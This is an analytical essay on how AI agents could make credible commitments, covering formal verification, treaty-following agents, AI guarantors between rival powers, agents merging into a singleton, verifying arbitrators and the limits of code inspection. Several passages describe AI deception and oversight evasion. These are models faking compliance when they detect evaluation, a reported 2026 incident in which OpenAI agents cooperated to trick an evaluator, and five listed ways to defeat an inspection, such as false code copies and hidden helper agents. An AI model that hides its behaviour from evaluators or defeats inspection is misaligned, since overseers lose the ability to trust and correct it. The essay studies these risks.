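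An exact method avoids this by considering both cases of every "max" separately, but n of them can produce 2ⁿ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. It also verified several properties of experimental networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 "max" units. Later tools can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually to show that tiny changes to one picture don't change its label. These classifiers are still far smaller than Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters.

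Defining the agreement may be a bigger obstacle than size. To verify that a delegate keeps an agreement, someone has to define mathematically what keeping it means for every possible input. That is feasible for "never pay more than 2,000 euros" but not for "negotiate in good faith".

A more practical approach is to verify a small program that stands between the model and the outside world. The Airlock in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* does roughly this by blocking any action that comes without a proof of compliance. If attestation shows that such a program controls the builder's account, the surveyor can be confident that no payment will break the spending limit, whatever the model does. So a delegate can make credible promises about every future case if a simple program can check them and fully controls the relevant actions.

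Even then, someone has to make sure that the running software matches the verified design. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, but Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

The law article *Treaty-Following AI* applies the idea of a bound delegate to states. A treaty-following agent generally obeys its government but refuses instructions and plans that would breach a designated treaty. The parties would write the treaty partly for these agents to follow, so that much of its enforcement would happen inside each state's own systems.

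AI could make it harder for a government to convince others that it will comply with a treaty, even if it sincerely means to. When a government orders officials to violate a treaty, some may refuse, tell a journalist, or worry about prosecution if the political mood changes. An AI agent loyal only to the government would do none of these things, and might breach the treaty without an order if it judged that this would help the government. Agents with built-in limits might solve this problem while requiring fewer intrusive inspections, which have often been an obstacle to arms control.

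One way to build such an agent with current AI models is to have it reason in writing before it acts:

1. It looks for parts of the treaty that its goal or plan might breach.
2. It works through the plausible interpretations of those provisions.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of an arbitration body, where the treaty allows this.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach, and refuses if that exceeds the legal risk the parties have agreed to accept.

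*Treaty-Following AI* cites some encouraging evidence of AI's legal ability. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup moot court competition. Judges gave the arguments average to superior scores, with a few near-perfect ones, but found their legal analysis weaker than their organization.

The article describes several ways the plan could fail. A model may fake compliance when it recognizes that someone is evaluating it, or violate clear prohibitions that conflict with its main goal. Attackers may hijack it. Its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models described the correct method for identifying customary international law but had not used it. A government could also route a forbidden task through another department whose agents the treaty doesn't cover. Publishing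 the agents' instructions would reduce suspicion of hidden bias, but each side would still need to verify that the other's agents run with those instructions and continue to do so.

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs are well suited to that last problem. A state could commit to a model together with the treaty text, and prove that a given decision came from both. For now, the length limits are a serious obstacle, because a detailed arms control treaty can exceed Sable's 16,384-token limit before the agent begins to reason about it. A valid proof would also show only that the agent had consulted the treaty. It could not show that the agent had interpreted the treaty correctly, or that no human officer or undeclared agent was doing what the treaty forbids.

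### Trusted AI systems as guarantors between rival powers

A more speculative proposal is that rival powers could hand their weapons to AI systems that both trust to carry out a deal. It builds on work by the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell. Because war is destructive, there is almost always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may fight anyway because they hide what they know, or because they can't commit to the settlement. Commitment is especially hard for a rising power, because it can't stop itself from demanding more once it is stronger. This problem is often called the Thucydides trap.

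Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, but each side loses 10 in the war. Each now has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each. But one state is rising, and next year its chance will be 80%. War will then be worth only 20 − 10 = 10 to the declining state, and the rising state will have to offer it little more than that. The declining state therefore does better by attacking now. If the rising state could commit to giving it 45 permanently, both would prefer peace, because the declining state would get 45 and the rising state 55, instead of 40 each.

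An AI system that controls the weapons and reliably follows fixed rules could make that promise binding. Rival AI systems might negotiate the rules, inspect each other's weights, train a common successor, or keep its weights in joint custody. The guarantee wouldn't have to be perfect, because even if the declining state gets nothing when the arrangement fails, it should accept 45 if the chance of failure is at most 1/9, since 45 × 8/9 = 40.

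The proposal can work only if the AI systems can construct such a deal and human leaders trust them. It lists several ways this could fail. A state might already have locked itself into a policy against bargaining. Two sides that each value the other's losses for their own sake might have no settlement that both prefer to war. Inspecting a model's weights doesn't by itself reveal how it will behave, and every verification method must itself be verified. One side could also subtly sabotage a jointly trained successor. The work might take so long that one power gains a decisive advantage first. Faster technological change makes this worse because it widens the gap between what a state can promise now and what it will later be able to take. The proposal offers no strong argument that AI will improve bargaining faster than it creates such dangers.

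A successful deal could also be bad for most people. If the AI systems are loyal to a few leaders rather than to their countries, those leaders could divide the world between themselves and make the division permanent.

An AI system that holds both sides' weapons would be a third-party enforcer, not a substitute for one, and it would have more power over the parties than any court has over states today. Unlike Hobbes's sovereign, it could make a promise before it took power, in the form of a program that both sides had examined. But that promise would have to hold in every future case, including unforeseen ones, and no current proof can establish this for a system of that size.

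## The case that agents would build an enforcer by agreement

If two rival powers built an AI system to hold their weapons, they would be creating an enforcer over themselves. Some writers expect good commitment technology to lead to something like this more generally. Agents that can make binding promises can also bind themselves to a common authority, and they have a reason to do so if it makes their other promises easier or safer. They might merge into a single agent, pay for a shared judge of promises, or buy protection from competing companies until one system has authority over them all.

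### Merging instead of trading

In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai starts with two companies that could gain by cooperating. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses when managers and employees pursue their own interests instead of the company's.

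Dai thinks merging would suit AIs much better than it suits companies. Two AIs could build a third that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, which score possible outcomes, and then give it all their information and assets. The new AI would have no lasting agency costs. The two AIs would need to check it only once, while building it, which Dai expects to be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. He concludes that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

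One AI might still keep its assets after the other has handed over everything. The two can prevent this by programming the successor to pursue the compromise only if both sides contribute. If only one does, the successor acts for that side alone, so neither loses by making the transfer.

LessWrong's *Values handshakes* applies the idea to AIs that might otherwise fight, using an example by Scott Alexander. An AI from Earth wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and an alien AI wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Both predict that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war. But a war would waste resources, the winner might be too weak to resist a third party, and the loser might destroy everything out of desperation. So they replace themselves with one AI that pursues both goals in a 60–40 mix.

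A calculation shows why both could prefer this. Suppose there are 100 plots of land. Each of 40 iron plots can yield 3 tons of paperclips or 1 ton of thumbtacks, each of 40 copper plots can yield 1 ton of paperclips or 3 of thumbtacks, and each of the other 20 can yield 2 tons of either. A war would ruin a fifth of each kind, and the winner would make 160 tons of its product on the rest. The merged AI weights a ton of paperclips at 0.6 and a ton of thumbtacks at 0.4. It makes paperclips on the iron plots, where paperclips score 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and thumbtacks score 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. It makes thumbtacks on the copper plots, where thumbtacks score 1.2 and paperclips 0.6, and paperclips on the remaining plots, where paperclips score 1.2 and thumbtacks 0.8.

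| | Paperclips (tons) | Thumbtacks (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| War (average) | 96 | 64 |
| Each kind of plot divided 60–40 | 120 | 80 |
| Merger with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 160 | 120 |

Two separate AIs could match the merger's output by dividing the land and then trading plots, but they would need a way to enforce the trades. The weight the stronger AI can demand in a merger is limited. If paperclips had a weight above 0.75, the merged AI would make them on the copper plots too, and the thumbtack AI would rather fight than merge. But an AI that could do more damage in a war might get a larger weight, which gives it a reason to arm before negotiating.

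### Goals that do not average well

Two months later, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described cases where this kind of merger fails. Suppose one AI cares only whether at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other only whether at least 60% becomes staples. They can't both succeed, but both fail if they fight a ruinous war or divide the universe equally. A successor that maximized the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the less likely goal would refuse to merge.

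Each AI might accept a successor that gave it about a 50% chance of getting its preferred outcome. But under standard decision theory, no agent can prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to both of them. Dai therefore suspects that rational AIs might agree to merge only into a successor that is irrational under that theory. One solution is for the successor to take control of both sides' assets and then toss a coin to decide how much weight to give each side's goals. Two separate AIs could not rely on such a coin toss, because the loser could still go to war.

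Different beliefs cause a similar problem. Dai imagines two AIs that find a locked safe. Each would gain 3 from the contents and lose 2 by trying a combination. Each is 90% sure of a different combination, so each expects to gain 2.7 from trying its own, which is more than the 2 it would lose. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect to gain only 1.35, and try neither. Both AIs can foresee this, so they would rather stay separate.

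Leskelä points out that merging utility functions suits transparent agents whose goals have a compact formal description, which today's neural networks lack. Such systems might still train a successor on a compromise between their goals, but checking the result would be much harder than checking the two weights in a merged utility function. Agreement is also harder when the agents are delegates. If the builder can shut down its delegate or change its instructions, the surveyor must accept that the builder could do the same to a joint successor, unless the builder gives up that control.

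Power could become concentrated without goals being merged. Dai's later post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), is about artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the work people do. Large companies are hard to run partly because the cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number. Copies of one AI that were all loyal to the same person would avoid much of this cost, so that person could profitably run a far larger part of the economy than any company does today. Unlike the two merging AIs, though, the people who lost their businesses to this more efficient competitor would not have agreed to the takeover.

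### A judge of promises without police

Leskelä considers a less drastic arrangement, in which agents stay separate and jointly build an arbitrator. The arbitrator would examine an agent that makes a promise and report whether the agent intends to keep it, but would not punish anyone. Agents that disagree about what the laws should be might still accept the arbitrator, since they need only believe that being able to make credible promises will benefit them on balance.

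The arbitrator has to be more capable than the agents it judges, because they can't detect one another's well-hidden plans to cheat. Leskelä assumes that the arbitrator would mainly need far more computing power, but doubts that even this would be enough, since biologists still mostly can't explain how a small worm's 302 neurons work, even with a map of the connections between them. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because such a map doesn't show how strong the connections are, whereas an AI's weights do. An arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on an agent's origins and history, and on small inconsistencies in its behavior.

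The agents will keep improving, so the arbitrator has to grow too, and the agents have to pay for that growth. Suppose 100 agents each gain 5 a year from promises they could not otherwise make, and the arbitrator costs 300 a year. Each agent pays 3 and is still 2 better off. If the agents become more capable and the cost doubles to 600, the arbitrator costs more than the total gain of 500, and they stop paying. Leskelä thinks the need for an arbitrator might also fade once the agents have made their most valuable commitments, in which case it would be a temporary expense during a dangerous early period.

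AI laboratories could build such a system, or a group of AIs could build it while watching each other for sabotage. Leskelä also mentions that an unusually trusted agent with its own goals could sell verification to gain resources and security.

A multipolar world has several independent centers of power. Leskelä thinks a world with a central power that punishes no longer meaningfully fits that description, but a world with an arbitrator that only verifies still does. That seems too optimistic, because an agent loses every deal that depends on its word if the arbitrator won't vouch for it, just as a trader whom the Maghribi merchants boycotted lost his commissions. Leskelä hopes the arbitrator would follow minimal rules against aggression, so that nobody could use it for extortion. But whoever writes those rules decides which promises anyone can make. The arbitrator would also know everyone's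 intentions and have more computing power than any of its clients, so they might have no way to find out if it lied.

### Protection companies that become one system

Merging and building an arbitrator are both deliberate, but Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) argues that something very like a state could arise even if nobody intended to create one. Nozick starts with people who have rights but no government. They form groups whose members defend each other. This is inconvenient, because everyone is always on call and a quarrelsome member can drag the rest into any dispute. So people pay companies to protect them, judge their complaints and punish offenders.

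Sooner or later, two companies reach different verdicts about a dispute between their clients. One tries to punish a person whom the other is defending. Nozick considers three outcomes:

1. One company always wins the resulting fights, and the loser's clients switch to it.
2. Each company wins near its own base. Clients move or change companies until each company controls a territory.
3. The companies are evenly matched, or see in advance that fighting would be endless and costly. They agree to obey a common court of appeal.

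In every case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system that judges disputes and enforces rights. Nozick thinks protection differs from most products because its value depends on how strong other people's protectors are. Someone with the second-strongest protector may be helpless against a client of the strongest, so weaker companies lose clients and become weaker still. He also expects the same company to end up doing both the judging and the enforcing, although he says only that the reasons are obvious. If he is right, an arbitrator that starts without force might later gain the power to enforce its rulings.

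He also asks who would enforce a bond, in which someone promises to forfeit something valuable if they disobey a judge's decision. A smart contract can enforce that promise if it already holds the asset, which was not an option in 1974. But it can't stop one protection company from attacking another's clients.

The economist Murray Rothbard, an anarchist whose arguments Nozick set out to answer, rejected the first two outcomes in an essay in Mises Daily. He thought it absurd to expect companies to fight, since war is expensive and drives clients away. He also argued that at least one side in any battle must be an aggressor, which conflicts with Nozick's assumption that all the companies act in good faith. This second objection is weaker, because two honest companies can each believe that the other's client is guilty. Nozick's third outcome does not require a fight.

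Rothbard and Nozick agree that clients would prefer companies with arrangements for settling disputes. According to *Anarchy State and Utopia Individualist Anarchism vs Minimal State*, Rothbard considers the resulting network stable and stateless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* questions Nozick's step from such a network to a single "dominant protective association", because the companies might keep competing over prices and the kinds of protection they offer.

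Who acts when a company defies the common court matters more than whether such a network counts as a state. The other companies can enforce the judgment if they are stronger together, but a company that outgrows all the rest can ignore the court, and Nozick's first outcome follows. Nozick thinks a boycott would be a poor substitute for force because it would work only if the offender could hide very little and its clients lost more from the boycott than they gained from its protection.

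### Consent, limits and exit

Bostrom's singleton is anything that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and settle the major coordination problems in its domain. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a single dominant AI, or a set of global norms that includes effective means of enforcing them. Dai's merged AI would qualify if everyone joined. Commitment technology itself might also qualify if every powerful agent ran code that enforced the same rules and nobody could avoid running it.

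These authorities differ from each other, and from Hobbes's sovereign, in ways that matter to the people and agents under them.

| | Who consents | Limits set in advance | Can anyone leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes's sovereign | All the subjects, to each other | None that subjects can enforce | No |
| Merged AI | The agents that merge, but perhaps not their principals | Its goals and weights | No, its founders have given up their assets |
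| Verifying arbitrator | The agents that use it | Its design, though it must keep growing | Yes, but they lose the deals that need it |
| Nozick's dominant company | Its clients | Other people's rights | Clients can cancel, but it still restricts how they enforce their own rights |

The founders can bind the merged AI before it has any power, as rival powers can with an AI guarantor. If they succeed, the merged AI also has its own reason to keep the goals they gave it, because an AI that values a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks would count a change to another mix as a loss. If the founders make a mistake, however, nobody is left to correct it. The merger also doesn't protect outsiders, such as people who want to use the land for food instead of paperclips and thumbtacks.

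Nozick's company respects outsiders more. It can't tax people or make them subscribe. It may forbid independents to punish its clients by unreliable methods, but it has to compensate the independents. They never consented to the ban, though, and the company decides which methods are too unreliable to allow.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan 2026) tries to limit an enforcer for AI agents by dividing its powers. One branch sets the rules for a task in smart contracts, another carries out the task inside secure hardware, and a third checks the result and can refer disputes to a judicial body. Agents that break the rules lose deposits. Ruan works for a foundation whose token would pay for the system, and he illustrates the design with a hypothetical financial settlement. Agents would have more say under this design than under Hobbes's sovereign, but it has not been tested against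 a branch that refuses to obey the others.

### Partial and overlapping arrangements

Agents may be able to get most of the benefits without putting anyone in charge. Leskelä suggests they could verify promises through networks of existing trust. Suppose A and B can understand each other because they share many components, and B and C trust each other because of their history. A and C can then make a deal through B, even though they can't judge each other directly.

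B would gain some power from this position. The Myerson value, a formula from cooperative game theory, divides the gains from a deal and gives a share to agents who connect others. If the deal between A and C is worth 6 and only B can connect them, each of the three gets 2. If a fourth agent, D, can also connect them, B and D get 0.5 each, and A and C get 2.5 each. A second verifier therefore cuts B's share by three quarters, which is a good reason to have several overlapping arbitrators. Leskelä is not confident that such networks would work in practice, because the trust they need may not exist where it matters most.

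The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues more broadly against aiming for an AI singleton. It describes civilization as already a kind of superintelligence, which combines the abilities of many people and institutions and increasingly favors voluntary cooperation. An attempt to build a singleton with good values could instead produce one with bad values. But this cooperation developed largely under governments, so it is weak evidence that agents could do without an enforcer.

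Even Dai expects the move toward a singleton to stop short in some cases. Minds that can't merge might instead rewrite themselves to share a common goal, with a trusted third party checking that everyone does. Once only two groups are left, no third party remains to check them. Two groups with many overlapping contracts might be good enough for trade, but when it comes to peace, the two most powerful groups in the world would be in the same position as Hobbes's kings.

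## Can an agent know which code the other will run?

Each side has to know what the other side's software will do, whether two AIs are merging into one, two states are giving their weapons to a joint guarantor, or two delegates are reading each other's code. Most of the theory of code inspection assumes that both sides know this. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) acknowledge that a player who shares its code still has to show that this code governs its behavior.

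### Five ways to defeat an inspection

Suppose the surveyor's delegate will send its maps once it reads the builder's code and finds that the builder's delegate will pay $100 for the maps and never resell them. The builder could cheat in several ways.

1. Show a false copy. The builder sends the surveyor an honest program and connects a different one to its bank account.
2. Replace the true code later. The program is genuine when the surveyor's delegate reads it on Monday. On Tuesday the builder installs a "security update", and the new version doesn't pay.
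3. Make the code unreadable. The builder hands over the real program, but the condition under which it refuses to pay is scattered across 50,000 lines or buried in the weights of a neural network.
4. Arrange the surroundings first. Before the inspection, the builder's delegate tells the bank to close the account on Tuesday, then deletes its own record of the order. Its code will try to pay, and the payment will fail.
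5. Use a second agent. The inspected delegate never resells the maps. Another of the builder's agents, unknown to the surveyor, can open the same folder and sells them.

Attestation helps guard against false copies and later replacement, provided the surveyor's delegate checks again at the moment of payment or the money can move only through the attested program. But even an honest builder needs to update the software, because software that nobody can repair stays vulnerable to theft. The two sides would have to agree on which updates to allow, and each update is a new program to inspect.

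Better methods of reading code help only when the code is hard to read. They can't reveal the second agent or the order to the bank, because neither is in the code. Escrow solves the problem with the bank, since the builder's money has already left its account. It does much less for the promise not to resell, because any agent the builder controls could break a promise not to do something, while a single program can carry out a promise to pay.

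### What undecidability rules out

Even if the surveyor's delegate has the true code, it still has to work out what the code does. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that every question about what programs do is undecidable, except trivial questions that have the same answer for all programs. "Will this program ever pay?" is therefore undecidable, but a program can check whether another is shorter than 1,000 characters, because length depends only on the text.

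No checker can correctly determine for every program whether it will pay. Suppose one could. The builder could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, doesn't pay if the result is "pays", and pays if the result is "doesn't pay". The checker would be wrong about this program.

Duclaux and colleagues give a version for inspectors with limited resources. Their AntiBot searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that it will defect against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, making the proof's conclusion false, which is impossible in a sound proof system. So no proof that short exists, and AntiBot defects. An inspector who can search through longer proofs can still prove that it defects, so a program that one inspector can't predict may still be predictable to another with more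 computing power.

Rice's theorem applies to a checker that has to judge every possible program. The surveyor's delegate doesn't have to, because it can answer "don't know" and refuse to trade. The builder wants the maps and can choose what to submit, so it has a reason to submit a program the delegate can check. For example, "When a file with this fingerprint arrives, send $100, and do nothing else" has only two cases, and anyone can check both. A builder with a more complicated program can attach a proof that it pays. If the builder submitted a program like AntiBot, the delegate would refuse to trade and the builder wouldn't get the maps.

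Finding a proof can also be far harder than checking it. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of Duclaux and colleagues' formalization in Lean. It took about two months and contains about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust the agents. Readers need to check only that ten definitions, and the logic library they rely on, mean what they should.

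But an honest delegate that is hard to check loses trades along with the dishonest ones, and a large neural network can't rewrite itself as two lines of code. Its answer to any one message is easy to find by running it, but there are too many possible messages to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different messages of 100 tokens. A small program that controls the money can avoid this problem for payments, but not for everything else a delegate might do.

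### Language models that read each other's programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models read code, using 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. The strategies averaged 76 lines of code, and 85 of them used random numbers. Each model had to predict whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the strategy to check the prediction.

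Names and comments might reveal what a strategy does, so they prepared two harder versions of the code. The masked version removed the comments and replaced the names of the strategies. The obfuscated version also replaced nearly every other name with a meaningless string. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct on masked code and 84.2% on obfuscated code. It scored 87.6% on the originals, so the names had hardly helped it. Overall, the models were less accurate on strategies that used random numbers.

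An error rate of 16% might be acceptable for small deals. Suppose each delegate recognizes whether the other is a fellow cooperator or a defector with probability a, and cooperates only with those it takes for cooperators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, two such delegates with independent errors average

2a² + 3a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² = 1 + a,

while an unconditional defector averages

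3(1 − a) + a = 3 − 2a.

At 84.2% accuracy, the cooperators each get 1.84 and the defector gets 1.32. Cooperating is better whenever accuracy is above two-thirds. At 84.2%, the temptation payoff could rise from 3 to about 24 before defection became the better choice.

This calculation assumes that a cheat submits an ordinary program and hopes for a mistake. A cheat with access to the same reader could test programs in private until it found one that the reader misjudged. If the reader misjudges 16% of defecting programs, that takes about six attempts on average. The test therefore overstates how well inspection works between adversaries. Nobody wrote the 239 strategies to deceive a reader, and changing names leaves a program's structure intact. Some of the strategies may also have been in the models' training data. But o4-mini dates from 2025, and newer models may read code better.

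Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximize their score, some to do so cooperatively and without deception, and some to mislead their opponents whenever that was to their advantage. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated this ten times. Before each match, an agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous match. The agent's new program also received the opponent's current code as input.

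The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's color, the opponent loses 2 points.

The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents in either game. They took some points from the cooperative agents, but so did the agents that maximized their own score. The researchers then simulated populations in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the score-maximizers drove out both other types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

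In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide the calculation behind a decoy function and a misleading comment. But the program it wrote contained neither, and the calculation was easy to see in the main loop. Deception may have failed partly because Kimi K2 was bad at it.

More importantly, every agent received its opponent's true code. None could show a false copy, change its program after the inspection or use a hidden helper, so the deceivers could only write misleading code. Both games also lasted many rounds, which gave agents other ways to protect themselves. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterward, when the agents could respond to earlier matches instead. The results are mild evidence that misleading code gives no great advantage among agents who meet repeatedly, and no evidence about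 the other four tricks.

### Cooperation on partial information

Companies will rarely show a rival all of a delegate's code. The rival may know only which company trained the model, or how it answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by replacing the opponent's code with a belief, which is a list of programs the opponent might be using and a probability for each. The belief depends on the opponent's real program but may not identify it.

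A program cooperates if it assigns a total probability of at least α to opponents it would cooperate with if it knew their code. A higher α makes it more cautious. Suppose FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, assigns a 70% probability to facing another FairBot and 30% to facing an unconditional defector. It cooperates if α is 0.6 and defects if α is 0.8.

The researchers define transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that an agent's belief removes, from 0 to 1. They tested eight programs with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, raising transparency in steps of 0.01. They used Lean to check the proofs of how the programs play, and other software to find the equilibria and simulate which programs would spread.

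Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When beliefs reflected how programs behave and α was 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With α at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough for cooperation, or 0.07 when beliefs reflected how similar the programs' code looked. With α at 1, cooperation required full transparency. Partly cooperative populations also appeared in narrow ranges at low transparency, but they never stabilized.

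A surveyor selling maps might accept an α of 0.5, but a state deciding whether to disarm would probably want one close to 1, and would need almost complete information about its rival. The exact thresholds apply only to these eight programs, and the single sharp threshold depends on an unproved assumption about the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but without a single sharp threshold.

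Players' beliefs in this model are incomplete, but no player can distort them by forging evidence. If players could secretly substitute other code, the extra cooperation would disappear. Duclaux and colleagues give testing as an example, since a delegate that can tell a test from a real deal can pass every test and still cheat.

### Cooperation with similar agents

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that know even less. Each agent sees a single number that measures how differently the two agents make this decision, and cooperates if the number is no higher than a threshold its principal has chosen. Suppose the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both principals choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, so the number never exceeds 1 and both agents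 always cooperate.

Now let the builder lower its threshold by a small amount x. Its delegate's limit falls by x and the gap grows by x, so its delegate defects with probability 2x. The surveyor's delegate sees the wider gap too, and defects with probability x. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting always gives the defector 1 more and the other player 2 less. The builder's average payoff therefore changes by

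2x × 1 − x × 2 = 0,

and it has no reason to lower its threshold. If mutual cooperation paid 3 and the temptation were 4, a defection would cost the other player 3, and the builder would lose x.

With a suitable measure of difference, this one number can support every cooperative outcome that full transparency can. It may also lead to fairer deals. Program equilibria include lopsided bargains in which the surveyor gets 1.2 and the builder 2.4. But in symmetric games of this kind, if the measure meets certain conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff whenever no other equilibrium is better for both. Treating the players very differently would require different programs, and then the agents would no longer be similar.

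Neural networks can learn this kind of cooperation, but they need preliminary training. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues trained pairs of networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player received −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. When each network learned the best reply to the other, all 26 pairs ended up at or near mutual defection. The researchers then tried training networks to do well against both exact copies of themselves and random opponents before training them against each other. This time, 26 of 28 pairs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage of training and less after the second.

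Language models can write such programs too. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents to write programs that cooperate with similar code. The agents wrote them separately, and the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both programs cooperated, both cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions also recommended starting cooperatively and suggested tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, as a fallback, so code similarity may not explain all of the cooperation.

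A measure of how similar two programs are can be as misleading as a false copy. If it compares text, a cheat can copy the surveyor's program, change only the line that makes the payment, and still score as very similar. The measure has to compare what the programs do in the decision at hand, which again requires predicting behavior, and somebody has to calculate it honestly.

### Revealing a secret under conditions

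Inspection can also expose things that the inspected agent has good reason to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries close to war over territory. The first doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. The second could admit inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defenses.

This example shows why war can result. Suppose the territory is worth 100, each side loses 10 by fighting, and a strong second country would win 80% of the time. War is then worth 80 − 10 = 70 to the second country and 20 − 10 = 10 to the first. If the first country thinks the second is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and a strong second country fights. If a strong second country admits the inspectors, the first country has to offer only about 70 to avoid war. But the first country can then attack the weak point, and the second loses, say, another 15. That would leave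 the second country with 55, so it would rather fight for an expected 70.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose programs that make disclosure conditional. The second country's program reveals its strength and its weak point only if the first country's program will respond by accepting an agreed division and leaving the weak point alone. If the strong country gets 80 and the other 20, each gets 10 more than it would from a war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any efficient outcome, provided that each player expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it without revealing their secrets to it.

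Each program might wait for the other to disclose first. They avoid this much as Oesterheld's simulating program does, by disclosing and cooperating without further checks with a small probability e, here with shared random numbers. The design also hides from each program how deep in the chain of simulations it is. A program that knew could behave well in simulations and cheat in the real game. The unconditional steps leave a small opening for cheats. The most a player can gain by deviating is

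u((1 − e)⁻² − 1),

where u is the largest payoff in the game. That is about 2% of u when e is 0.01, and about 11% when e is 0.05.

This works only if disclosures are true. In the model, players can withhold private information but can't misrepresent it, so a weak country can't pose as a strong one. Reading a player's program might also reveal its private information before any condition for disclosing it is met. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate part of the code, or putting copies of both agents in a sealed box. The copies could read everything inside but report only the agreed actions and disclosures, and the box would erase its contents if either tried to send out anything else. They argue that the box needs no mediator, because it makes no strategic decisions. Both sides would still have to trust whoever built it and know that the copies inside match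 the agents outside.

### Developers and their own models

A company testing its own model has advantages no rival will get. It has the true weights, knows how it trained the model and can run as many tests as it can afford. If the company still can't predict what the model will do, an outside inspector is unlikely to do better.

Recent evidence comes from a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, each published a report on the incident in August. According to Duclaux and colleagues, the reports describe agents that worked together to trick the evaluator.

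Duclaux and colleagues find this cooperation puzzling. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which seems irrational for an agent that cares only about its own result. A prediction from standard game theory would have been wrong. Inspecting one of these agents alone might not have revealed what they would do together, and a hidden second agent poses the same difficulty.

One incident doesn't give an error rate, and an evaluation is very different from an ordinary sale. Still, OpenAI had the real weights and presumably didn't want its agents to trick the evaluator. A rival with a true copy of a frontier model should therefore not assume that it knows what the model will do.

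### A test with paid cheats

The experiments on code reading, partial transparency and similarity all gave agents true information about each other. A decisive experiment would pay some teams to falsify that information. These teams would build delegates from frontier models, control the computers they ran on, and keep any money they gained by breaking a deal. They would have weeks to study the inspection method and prepare, so they could try all five tricks. Other teams would earn money only by keeping their deals. The inspectors would not know which teams were which, and would have only as much access as a real rival might grant.

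The results would have to include both how often the inspectors accepted honest delegates and how many of the accepted deals ended in betrayal. Both are needed because an inspector that rejected everyone would avoid every betrayal without allowing any deals.

The acceptable rate of betrayal depends on the stakes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, a cooperator gains 1 from a kept deal and loses 1 from a betrayal, compared with mutual defection, so dealing is worthwhile if fewer than half of the accepted partners cheat. If the loss from a betrayal is 1,000 times the gain from a kept deal, as it might be in an agreement to disarm, the limit is about one in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that, the inspectors would have to accept about 3,000 independent deals without a betrayal. They would also have to repeat the test as models improved, since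 better models may help cheats as much as inspectors.

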